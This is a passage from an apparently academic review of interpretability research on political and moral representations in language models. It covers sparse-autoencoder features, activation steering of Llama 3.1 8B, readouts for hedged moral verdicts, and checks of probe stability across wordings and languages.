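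The training text is another problem, because Tam's dictionary contains only features that help reconstruct tweets. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that, for a small Qwen chat model, a sparse autoencoder trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better, and gave more useful features for steering refusals, than one trained on other text. A dictionary built from tweets may have no feature for "the user wants my opinion" or "this is a topic to be careful with". Activity of that kind would end up in the error term or in the nearest available feature, which might well be the one for formal writing.

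*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with the same limit of 64 active features but a dictionary of 2.1 million, trained it on documents like those used in pretraining, and then applied it to chat conversations. This setup has a much better chance of covering what happens in a chat, although broad training text doesn't guarantee that features work on every kind of material. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features that show whether a question is answerable and found that individual features transferred inconsistently to new kinds of material. Ordinary probes did better than the features within a single kind of material.

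Even the number five depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the runs trained a dictionary of 131,000 features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, the type Tam used, were more sensitive to the starting weights than those with the older penalty. A different run might split the anti-Biden feature into several or merge it with another, so the finding would be more convincing if it held across several dictionaries.

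### Steering the base and Instruct models alike

Tam next tested whether the features affect what the two models write. Tam scaled each feature's direction to unit length, multiplied it by −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6, and added the result to the activation at layer 18. The experiment used two policy features, three features that Tam classes as "register" (style and tone), and the full probe direction as a control. With 12 prompts, this gave 6 × 5 × 12 = 360 generations per model, including 72 unsteered ones at strength zero.

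The clearest example came from the prompt "DEI programs in the federal government are", where DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. The base model continued with "a joke" when pushed along the anti-Biden feature and called the programs a moral imperative when pushed along the progressive feature. The Instruct model described the programs' official aims in both cases. Neither model changed its advice on the steak prompt.

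The Instruct model was clearly harder to move, but its answers still differed. Under the progressive push, it wrote that the programs address "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups, a phrase missing from its other answer. Tam acknowledges a subtle shift in framing here, but if the framing can still change, the path isn't fully severed.

Tam also measured how far each push moved the partisan score:

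| Direction | Tam's label | Shift in score at strength 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe | Control | 12.00 |
| Anti-Biden rhetoric | Policy | 1.46 |
| Progressive advocacy | Policy | −1.28 |
| Energy, taxes and spending | Register | 1.29 |
| Institutional voice | Register | −1.16 |
| Formal discourse (32143) | Register | 0.44 |

The shifts are the same in both models. Tam takes this as a sign that the Instruct model's representation still responds to steering even though its text doesn't. But steering shifts a probe's score automatically, whatever the model writes. To show that the partisan signal persists inside the Instruct model, Tam would have to measure it some layers after the one where the steering is applied.

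Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. With an alignment of 0.027, a push of 6 along the formal-discourse feature should shift the score by 0.16, but the steering table lists 0.44. The full probe's shift of 12 is also twice what a push of 6 along a unit vector should give. If every shift in the table is doubled, the expected figure for formal discourse is still only 0.32. The numbers agree if, in addition to the doubling, 0.027 describes the feature's direction before Tam scaled it to unit length, and its original length was about 0.74. The mismatch may therefore be only a matter of units, but until someone settles it, we shouldn't combine figures from the steering table with those from the score decomposition.

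The labels are debatable too. Tam classifies a feature for energy, taxes and spending as register, although those are policy subjects. That feature shifts the score about as much as the progressive policy feature. The contrast between policy and style depends on how Tam read the tweets that activate each feature most strongly, and another reader might sort the features differently.

### The same Instruct model writing partisan text

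In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam had already made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write partisan text by pushing it along the full probe direction on 150 prompts. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when pushed left, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. On a $15 minimum wage, the model pushed left cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, that found gains for about 41 million workers, while the model pushed right cited one by the libertarian Cato Institute that found costs of $1,200 a year for an average family.

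The push reversed the model's stance as expected on two of the four policy prompts that Tam prints, but not on the other two. On repealing Obamacare, the model opposed repeal whether it was pushed left or right, and changed only the people it cited. The other prompt was about enlarging the Supreme Court, an idea that has come mainly from Democrats. When pushed left, the model attacked the idea and attributed the attack to Barack Obama. When pushed right, it called the idea a power grab by Trump, then argued that a law providing for thirteen justices would be constitutional.

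The model also invented quotations. For example, it claimed that Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, had given a specific estimate of the tax rise that Medicare for All would require. Tam found no source for such statements, but the speakers are real and the model got their broad political alignments right. This suggests that the direction encodes information about who tends to say what. When Tam asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Steering did not affect its advice on which car to buy.

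Removing the probe direction did not reliably make the model neutral. The model then gave a bland biography of Bernie Sanders, but it completed the Medicare sentence with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests three possible reasons for the remaining tilts: the model may have a left lean spread throughout its weights, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may restore what was removed at layer 18. The first explanation doesn't fit the Medicare answer, which is conservative.

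These results are striking, but Tam reports no success rate for the 150 prompts and no comparison with a random direction of the same size. The printed examples leave out the unsteered answers, so we can't see which were non-answers before steering. We also can't tell whether the model was easier to push to one side, which would have been some evidence of a leaning.

### Is the connection cut or only weaker?

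The two experiments used the same Instruct model and the same layer. The model's answers stayed balanced under steering in one experiment but were one-sided in the other.

| | *The Amplifying Mirror* | *The Neutral Mask* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts steered | 150 | 12 |
| Directions | Full probe | Five features, with the full probe as a control |
| Strength | 15–30% of the activation's length | A vector of length 3 or 6 |
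| Instruct model's text | Often partisan | Balanced |

Tam is aware of the tension. *The Neutral Mask* cites the earlier result as proof that the neutrality is fragile, and calls it a mask over intact partisan geometry. But if a push along the probe direction changes the Instruct model's stance, that direction can still influence the text. At most, post-training can have removed the influence of particular features at particular strengths.

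The choice of direction could explain much of the difference. Going by Tam's table, a push along the anti-Biden feature moves the partisan score only an eighth as far as an equal push along the full probe. The Instruct model may also need a bigger push than the base model. If so, post-training raised a threshold, and pushes of 12 or 24 along the same feature would eventually produce partisan text, unless they first made the model incoherent. Tam's control condition applied the full probe direction to the Instruct model at a strength of 6, and the text it produced should help decide between these explanations. But *The Neutral Mask* reports only the shift in score for that condition, and its example texts come from the two policy features.

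We can't tell which experiment used the stronger push without knowing how long the activations are. A vector of length 6 is a push of 15% to 30% only if the activation's length is between 20 and 40. If the length is 10, it is a 60% push, and the Instruct model resisted a stronger push than those that had changed its stance. If the length is 100, it is a 6% push, and the resistance is unremarkable. Tam also describes the earlier strengths both as a share of the activation's length and as proportional to its existing projection on the probe. For an activation of length 10 with a projection of 0.2, a 15% push would have length 1.5 under the first description and 0.03 under the second.

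The format of the prompts may matter even more. Assistant models normally receive a message inside a *chat template*, a set of special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Several completions in *The Amplifying Mirror* look like scraped web pages, with a columnist's byline, a publication date and time, or a podcast introduction. Assistant models tend to write like this when they receive text without the template and simply continue it. If Tam used the template in one experiment but not the other, that alone could have made the model more partisan in the experiment without it.

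There is good evidence that much of an assistant's behaviour depends on the template. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a separate direction in each. A feature counts as chat-specific if its direction has almost no length in the base model. Of these features, 40% fired mainly on the template's markers.

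Minder and colleagues then built a hybrid by taking the base model's activations at the middle layer, replacing only those at the template's markers with the chat model's, and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Its predictions were at least as close to the real chat model's as those they got by adding the more chat-specific half of the features at every position. An assistant commits to a hedge or a refusal in the first few words of its reply. Minder and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differ more than three times as much over those words as over the whole reply.

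If Llama works the same way, reading or steering could give different results at a template marker, in the middle of a tweet-like sentence, and partway through a reply. The cleanest check would test every combination of the conditions in Tam's two papers. It would steer the base and Instruct models along the features and along the full probe, with and without the template, at strengths set to the same fraction of the activation's length. Readers who don't know which way each answer was steered could then rate its stance.

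The work by Minder and colleagues also shows the risk of calling a feature absent. Their first crosscoder used the same kind of penalty as Tam's early autoencoders, and most of the features it marked as specific to the chat model were also in the base model. Either the penalty had shrunk the base model's version to zero, or other features represented the same thing there. A TopK-style rule largely fixed this, but they still could not distinguish a feature that post-training had created from an old one that now fired on different texts. Similarly, post-training may have disconnected Tam's silent policy features, or the model may now use them for something that the 84 prompts don't bring up.

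### The limits that Tam states

Both papers study a single model of 8 billion parameters. Tam chose it because its weights are public and the work fits on one graphics processor, although the final pipeline took more than 50 hours of processor time and about 7 terabytes of storage. Larger models may spread partisanship over several layers or resist steering better. Other companies also train for different behaviour. Tam's example is Grok, whose developers appear to want a distinctive editorial voice, and whose post-training may not teach neutrality as the norm. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, whose weights are not public.

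Tam also accepts that the probe defines partisanship as whatever separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, which may not match other ideas of political leaning. Tam replies that steering along the direction changes the text in partisan ways, so the direction must capture something the model uses. This reasonably supports the claim that the direction represents partisan speech, but even a model that favours neither side needs such a representation to write both halves of a balanced answer.

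## Reading a moral verdict when the model gives none

Tam's labels, like those used for the other political probes, did not record what the model itself would choose. Moral questions allow better labels because assistants answer many of them plainly. A model that hedges about a trolley dilemma will still answer that mocking a crying child is wrong. A researcher can train a readout on the verdicts a model gives openly, then apply it to dilemmas where the model gives none.

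### From clear cases to hedged ones

The procedure would run as follows:

1. Write several hundred questions about whether someone should do something, ask each one many times, and keep those that always get the same plain verdict. The label is the model's own verdict, whatever people think of it.
2. Save the activation at the last token before each reply and fit a direction that separates approval from disapproval, such as the difference of means. Rescale the scores so that clear approvals average 1 and clear disapprovals average −1.
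3. Test the readout on clear cases about subjects left out of the training. Half the questions should ask whether the action is wrong, so that the readout can't succeed by predicting "yes".
4. Apply it to dilemmas that get a hedge, again at the last token before the reply.
5. In separate conversations, make the model choose, with the options in both orders, and compare its choices with the scores.

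Raw agreement can mislead in the last step. If the model chooses to intervene in 90% of the dilemmas, a readout that always returns "intervene" agrees with it 90% of the time. The AUC avoids this, because a readout that always gives the same score gets only 0.5. The readout should also beat a predictor that uses only features of the text, such as the number of lives saved. Even then, it may only track the answer the model would probably give if pressed, without influencing the hedge.

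No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have carried out this design on hedged moral answers, though some have built parts of it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes at the end of each of four reasoning steps to predict how far the step drew on each of five ethical frameworks. These predictions don't show which side the model leans toward, because its reasoning can focus on consequences throughout without reaching a recommendation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) came closer to reading a verdict. It found that in chat models the direction for approving or disapproving is largely separate from the one for refusing, but it studied harmful requests rather than contested dilemmas.

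### Where the design breaks

Hedged cases have no correct label, because the model doesn't state a verdict as it does in clear cases. The only substitute is the model's answer to a forced choice, and under hypothesis (d) the forced-choice format itself produces that answer. If the readout favours pulling the lever and the model then picks "leave it", either the readout is wrong or the options have changed the answer.

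*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that many apparent refusals to decide a dilemma were replies in the wrong format. Small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on how often models gave a valid decision, and many models needed only one or two attempts to give one. Researchers should remove these formatting failures before looking for concealed verdicts.

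Hedged cases also differ in kind from clear ones. There is little to be said for mocking a child, whereas a dilemma sets two considerations against each other. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, compared the two kinds of case in small base models, starting from six "moral foundations" from psychology, such as care and authority. One set of probes learnt to tell sentences about a single foundation from neutral sentences. Another did the same for dilemmas between two foundations, such as that of a nurse who breaks protocol to spare a dying patient hours of agony.

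The plane containing the two foundations' directions accounted for less than half of the dilemma's direction, though for 2.7 times as much as a mismatched pair of foundations did. If the dilemma were only a combination of its two foundations, its direction would lie entirely in that plane. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension, "not a pre-resolved judgment".

The result is a good reason to doubt that a readout trained on clear cases will work on dilemmas. It is weaker evidence that the model has no verdict, because the probes were trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, which doesn't require finding a verdict. Some of the unexplained part is probably noise, since there were only 20 dilemmas for each pair of foundations and each activation has 2,048 numbers.

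### What a readout trained on clear cases would pick up

Liga and colleagues' November 2026 study of 14 models suggests that such a readout would learn something broader than morality. They gave seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, pairs of phrases to complete, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "mocking" in place of "comforting". Each phrase's score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "right", minus that of 14 negative words. The difference between the two scores measured the model's preference for the better action.

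The test set contained 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other norms (prudence, manners, taste and evidence) and 40 pairs about things, such as a good or bad harvest. Five annotators had confirmed the categories without knowing which were intended.

Liga and colleagues looked for the components behind the verdicts by running the worse phrase with one attention head's output copied from the better phrase, then measuring how far the score moved. They had already used earlier material to pick the ten heads in each model that best moved moral answers. On the new pairs, those heads carried about the same share of the total effect for moral judgments as for judgments by other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the phrase ended in "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't (0.84 to 0.96). The models apparently use the same pathway to judge moral violations,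 such as theft, and breaches of other norms, such as a rude remark.

Liga and colleagues then disabled or altered parts of the models. The figures for attention heads are medians across models:

| Intervention | Change in the moral preference | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the ten heads' output with its average | −23% with "morally", −18% without | −28% and −21% for other norms; about −1% for ten random heads |
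| The same, on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a public test of moral judgment | −37% to −39% | −1% to −3% for random heads |
| The same, when the model picks option A or B | −24% | −21% for other norms; −5% to −7% for random heads |
| Remove or exchange the Jacobian lens direction for moral words | −2% to −11% in seven of eight models | Less or no change for other pairs |
| Replace the output of neurons that best separate moral from other norms | −5% to −9% in four Llama models, without "morally" | −2% to +1% for other norms |

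They also computed a direction from acceptable and unacceptable phrases about non-moral norms and added it at three-quarters of each model's depth. In all 14 models, this raised the scores of both phrases in a pair by 40% to 240% of the difference between their scores, whether the pair was about morals, manners or harvests.

The pathway is active even when there is no action to judge. When the word "morally" was left out, the ten heads carried the same share for pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, as for judgments of conduct. This is a serious problem for a verdict readout, because in a trolley dilemma people die whatever the model recommends. A readout trained on clear cases could give a negative score because of the deaths, and a researcher could mistake that score for a verdict against pulling the lever.

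Liga and colleagues selected sparse autoencoder features that separate moral from neutral prompts, but these features mostly detected the word "morally". The phrase "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them almost as strongly as a moral phrase did. Across 14 feature dictionaries, such phrases about things produced 70% to 99% of the activation that moral phrases did. Without the word, activation on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier value. Finding these features active during a hedge would therefore show only that the prompt used a moral word.

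The models hold information about which standard applies. When asked to complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, every model gave the annotators' standard the highest probability for 81% to 92% of the prompts, where guessing would give 20%. The Jacobian lens picked out moral matters with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99, even when the prompt named no standard. This information could help an assistant decide when to hedge, but it affects the verdict only slightly (fourth row of the table).

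Instruction tuning left the pathway largely in place. Liga and colleagues compared how the effect was distributed across all the heads in each base model and its tuned version. The two distributions had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven model pairs and 0.78 in the other. So a tuned model that hedges probably still has the means to judge actions. But they gave the tuned models plain text without a chat template, so the results describe how those models finish sentences rather than how they answer users.

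The third row of the table points to a possible problem with the last step of the design. When the models picked between options labelled A and B, only 6 of the 14 had their moral choices damaged more by disabling the ten heads than by disabling any of the random sets. In two tuned models, the preference grew. Some models may therefore use different components to make a forced choice than to call an action right or wrong. A readout could then identify a model's evaluation correctly but fail to predict its choice.

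### Eleven trolley replies without a recommendation

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined the internal computation of a model while it was hedging, the same model Tam studied. Each of their 31 trolley prompts set five lives against one. Fifteen varied the means of diverting the trolley, from pulling a lever to lying to the conductor, and the other 16 kept the lever but varied who the people were.

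The researchers kept one reply per prompt. Of the 31 replies, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it, and 11 made no definite recommendation. The one against intervening was for a case with five wealthy people on the main track and a homeless person on the other. The 11 without a recommendation included the reply to the plain lever version, which ended with "the decision ultimately depends on one's moral and philosophical perspective". Seven of the 11 were replies to prompts that varied the people.

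Some of these non-answers openly favor one option. In a trolley problem with five family members on one track and a stranger on the other, the model called pulling the lever the most rational choice, then wrote that there was no one right answer. Dasdan and colleagues counted a reply as a recommendation only if the model clearly adopted a position, and they marked several cases as borderline.

All 31 replies also include a confidence rating out of 10. The published ratings average 7.36 for the 11 replies without a recommendation and 8.45 for the other 20. A rating of 7 or 8 in a reply without a verdict might mean that the model reached one and withheld it. But every reply includes a rating, so it was presumably part of the task, and the model may have given a number without having reached a verdict.

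Dasdan and colleagues got their internal evidence from a tool made by the research organisation Transluce, which lists active neurons with automatically written descriptions. They labelled a neuron as ethical if its description used a word such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness" in a relevant sense. About 5% of the listed neurons qualified. In the trolley prompts, the most active ethical neuron typically ranked third by activation, compared with ninth in the study's other moral prompts, and ethical neurons were about four times as common in the top ten as in the whole list.

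Much of that ranking depends on a single neuron, whose description refers to ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. If that neuron isn't counted as ethical, the fourfold excess falls to about twofold. It was among the top ten for all 31 prompts, so its presence can't distinguish the replies that recommend intervening from the one that recommends against it or the 11 that recommend nothing. The overall share of ethical neurons doesn't distinguish replies with a recommendation from those without one either. Averaging the paper's figures for each prompt gives 5.3% for both groups.

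Other highly ranked descriptions matched the prompt's setting. A neuron for "Override" appeared when the prompt involved a software override, and one for pulling levers appeared for 7 of the 16 prompts that kept the lever. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may select the frame in which the model answers, but they note that simple word matching would produce the same pattern.

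None of this can show which verdict, if any, the 11 replies concealed. The descriptions name subjects but don't indicate which side the model favored. The neuron data also come from a different run of each prompt, so a hedged reply may be paired with neurons from a run that ended in a recommendation. Each neuron's score is its peak over the prompt and the reply together, which mixes the model's state before answering with its response to its own arguments. The researchers didn't change any activations, so they can't tell which neurons affected the answer.

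Repeated runs would help even without a probe. A model's activations at the last token before the reply depend only on the prompt, apart from tiny numerical differences, so they are the same whether the sampled reply is a recommendation or a hedge. Suppose the plain lever prompt produces 60 recommendations to pull, none to refrain and 40 hedges in 100 runs. We could use the 60 recommendations to label the activations that also preceded the 40 hedges as "pull". With one run per prompt, we don't know whether any of the 11 prompts usually gets a hedge.

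### How often models take an undecided option

A model could also hedge because it has no preference between the options. One way to test this is to allow indecision as an answer. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and the scenarios came from earlier experiments with people.

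When they had to pick a patient, people went against the majority in 17.31% of answers. The figure for models ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The human figure includes disagreement between individuals who may each be certain, while each model's figure comes from repeated runs of one system, so the gap doesn't show that people are less decided. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would query a single model repeatedly, which is reasonable for their purpose but doesn't help measure indecision.

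In their second experiment, they added the option of flipping a coin, and people used it in most scenarios. The models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

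This counts against the idea that models are usually undecided about dilemmas once they see a list of options, but it doesn't show that they had a verdict before seeing the list. Even a near-certain choice can depend on the order of the options. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the scenarios when the researchers described the patients in the opposite order.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 decisions in which 132 people either picked a patient or flipped a coin. None of the models chose the coin flip before training. All of them did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin flips fell on cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. So a model can learn to express indecision without learning when people are undecided. The same could be true of an assistant that learns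 to hedge during post-training, so a hedge is weak evidence that the considerations are evenly balanced for the model.

### Withheld or balanced: a dilemma with invented scores

The following figures are invented. Three assistants, A, B and C, all hedge when a trolley is about to kill five people and pulling a lever would kill one person instead. We ask each assistant, in separate conversations, whether to pull the lever and whether to leave it alone. Just before each reply, we take a score from the readout trained on clear cases. Call the score p for the question about pulling and q for the question about leaving the lever alone. Then

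t = (p − q) / 2

c = (p + q) / 2

Here t is the preference for pulling, and c is whatever affects both questions alike, such as the deaths in the story or acquiescence.

Assistant A scores p = 0.5 and q = −0.7, so t is 0.6. Assistant B scores −0.3 on both questions, so t is 0 and c is −0.3. If we had asked B only about pulling, we would have read its −0.3 as a mild verdict against pulling. Assistant C has the same two scores as B.

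To distinguish B from C, we change the number of people on the main track and force the assistants to choose. The table gives t and, in brackets, the share of forced choices in favour of pulling.

| People on the main track | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 (5%) | −0.6 (5%) | 0.0 (5%) |
| 5 | 0.6 (95%) | 0.0 (50%) | 0.0 (95%) |
| 100 | 0.8 (100%) | 0.7 (100%) | 0.0 (100%) |

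Assistant A's results fit a withheld verdict, because even before it hedges about five people, the readout favours the side it later chooses. Assistant B seems balanced at five. Its score there is zero, but the same readout gives clear scores in both directions when the numbers change, so the readout appears to work for this model. We can't tell from C's zero whether it is balanced. Either the readout doesn't work on dilemmas for this model, or the model reaches a verdict only when it has to choose. We could check by taking another reading after C has seen the options. If the scores then match its choices, the readout works and the forced-choice format probably produced the verdict.

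The conclusions about A and B both need a further control. A's readout might reflect only how many people are in danger, so we need dilemmas with the same numbers but different choices. Suppose A chooses to pull the lever but chooses not to push a man off a footbridge to save five. A readout that reflected only the number of lives at stake would favour acting in both cases, but one that tracks the verdict should change sign.

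B's 50% could also come from position bias, if B always picks whichever option comes first, so we should look at each order separately.

We also need to know how precisely we have measured B's zero. Liga and colleagues decided in advance to treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to matter, and we can set a similar margin for t, say −0.2 to 0.2. If 20 rewordings of the dilemma give an average of 0.02 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.12, the whole interval lies within the margin and we can call B balanced. If the average is the same but the interval runs from −0.50 to 0.54, B could still have a strong verdict on either side.

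## Checking that the leaning holds across wordings, languages and roles

A leaning is a consistent tendency, so one score on one question can't establish it. If a readout changes from support for rent control to opposition when the question is reworded from active to passive voice, it hasn't measured a position on rent control. But researchers use "stable" for several properties, and a readout can have one without the others.

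### Three checks and their measures

A probe's direction is stable if different samples of training texts produce nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity. For Tam's partisan probe, the similarity between directions from different cross-validation folds is about 0.90 from layer 14 on, although such folds usually share most of their training texts.

The scores are stable if a question gets about the same score when we paraphrase, negate or translate it. We check this by comparing the variance across wordings of the same question with the variance between questions.

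Scores from different questions on the same issue should also agree. To check this, we can rank a set of issues by their scores on one group of questions, rank them again using other questions on the same issues, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

As an invented example, suppose two halves of the training texts give the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A question about rent control produces the activation (0.6, 0.2), which scores 0.60 on the first direction and 0.52 on the second. A paraphrase produces (−0.1, −0.2), which scores −0.20 and −0.22. The two directions give similar scores for each wording, but both scores change from positive to negative when the question is paraphrased.

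Here are the scores on the first direction for three issues. We reverse the sign for the negated question, so a model with a consistent view would get the same score for all three wordings.

| Issue | Original | Paraphrase | Negation, sign reversed | Average | A different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Minimum wage | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
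| Inheritance tax | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The variance between the three averages is 0.007 and the average variance within a question is 0.24, so wording accounts for 97% of the total. The rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.5. (With only three issues that figure means little, and a real test would need dozens.)

A model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue would have no variance between questions, so we should also compare the spread across wordings with how far the average score is from a calibrated neutral point.

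### Rewording and negating a question

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) made this kind of comparison for stated answers in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*. Four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated 239 statements from voting-advice tools on a seven-point scale, 30 times each. The researchers then rewrote the statements in six ways. Two reversed the meaning, by adding "not" or using an opposite such as "unable". The other four kept the meaning and changed only the grammar, for example by using the passive or starting with "It is...".

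When the researchers compared original statements with passive versions on Gemma 3 4B, the variance was 2.25 between statements, 0.62 from switching to the passive, and 0.05 from repeating the same prompt. The topic of the statement therefore mattered most, but grammar accounted for about a fifth of the total variance. In Qwen3 14B, it accounted for about an eighth.

Variance in the raw answers can't measure consistency on negated statements, because a consistent model should change its answer when a statement is negated. Huang and colleagues also counted *flips*, which for a negated pair means clearly agreeing with both statements or clearly disagreeing with both. The highest flip rates ranged from 14.3% for Qwen3 14B to 27.0% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models flipped less, but they also gave clear answers less often. A pair counts only if both answers are clear, so a move from agreement to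 neutrality isn't a flip.

To find out where in the model wording affects the answer, the researchers ran the model on the rewritten statement but replaced the activation at the last prompt position with the one from the original. In middle-to-late layers, this largely restored the original distribution of answers. Political probes often read the same position and similar layers, so their scores should change with the wording too. If a probe's scores stay fixed while the model's answers change, the probe isn't measuring what determines those answers.

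*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) offers a design for checking whether a leaning holds across question types. It takes a politician's social media post and asks the model about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support. It also has the model reply to the post and comment on it. A researcher could take a readout before each of these seven responses and check whether the readouts favour the same side.

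### Reversed polarity in probes without labels

*Contrast-Consistent Search* trains a probe without labels, which makes it attractive for contested questions that have no answer key. The researcher appends "Yes" to one copy of a statement and "No" to another. The probe gives each copy a score between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two scores add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both. Any feature that differs consistently between the copies can satisfy the formula, so the result may not reflect the model's belief in the statement, though people often interpret it that way. Swapping the two ends of the scale satisfies the formula equally well, so the training doesn't determine which end means "true".

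Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested these probes on 16 models. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, the statements differed only by a "not". If q⁺ and q⁻ are the scores for the harmful statement, their *contradiction index* is

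C = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

The index is high when the probe's scores imply agreement with both statements or disagreement with both. In one of the paper's examples, "Yes" scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of 0.77. Scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20.

A second measure, *polar consistency*, measures how closely accepting one statement matches rejecting its opposite. It averages the squared gaps between p⁺ and q⁻ and between p⁻ and q⁺. The result gets a minus sign if the probe favours the safe statement with one suffix and the harmful statement with the other. The ideal value is zero, but a probe that returns 0.5 for everything also gets zero, so this measure isn't enough by itself.

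The same uninformative probe has a contradiction index of 0.5. In the larger Llama and Gemma models, the median index was 0.41 where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy. A probe can therefore classify statements fairly well and still give weakly opposed scores to a statement and its opposite.

Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 and the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. The two ways of building pairs differed by only 0.03 and 0.07. This is good evidence that the probes respond to negation rather than just to an extra word. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the harmful statements were also offensive and the probes could be detecting offensiveness. Pairs such as "abortion should be legal" and "abortion should be illegal" would be a better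 test for political use, since neither wording is a slur.

### The same question in another language

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to seven models in 14 languages. They used 11 paraphrases of the request, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition". The political statements stayed the same, so this part of the study tests only whether the wording of the request affects the answers.

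Language clearly affected the measured leaning. Aya Expanse 32B's scores differed significantly in 53 of the 91 language pairs on the social axis and in 44 on the economic axis. English answers were often among the most left-wing and libertarian.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained a probe on each attention head using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. The best head reached an accuracy of 0.90. They then steered 256 of the 1,024 heads along difference-of-means directions. The English answers moved as intended under all 11 paraphrases, and the answers in four other languages also shifted, but the model often stopped giving valid answers. This table shows the average number of invalid answers out of 62 at a steering strength of 25:

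| Language | Unsteered | Pushed conservative | Pushed liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

More than half of the Turkish answers were invalid after the model was pushed in the liberal direction, so its position there is based on fewer than half of the statements. Gurgurov and colleagues didn't report how accurate the English probes were on text in other languages. A more direct check would be to score translations of the same statements and compare the variance across languages with the variance across statements.

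The language of the test can change which model looks more left-wing. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compared five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed relative to English. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares orderings pair by pair, is zero when five of ten pairs reverse. Some of the reversed pairs were nearly tied in English, but the broad pattern persisted with independently made translations.

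Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat the results as positions measured with a particular questionnaire in a particular language, and don't conclude that a model has different politics in each language. They also report a contrary finding by Weeber and others, who used 239 voting-advice statements in five western European languages and found very few significant differences. That study included only the six of 15 models that passed its robustness criteria, which may have favoured stable results.

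A larger test suggests how both findings could be right. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. Language often shifted the compass position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10, which matters for a model near the centre but hardly at all for one at −7. When the researchers assigned political personas, however, the personas usually kept their relative positions in every language.

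### From Congress to the European Parliament

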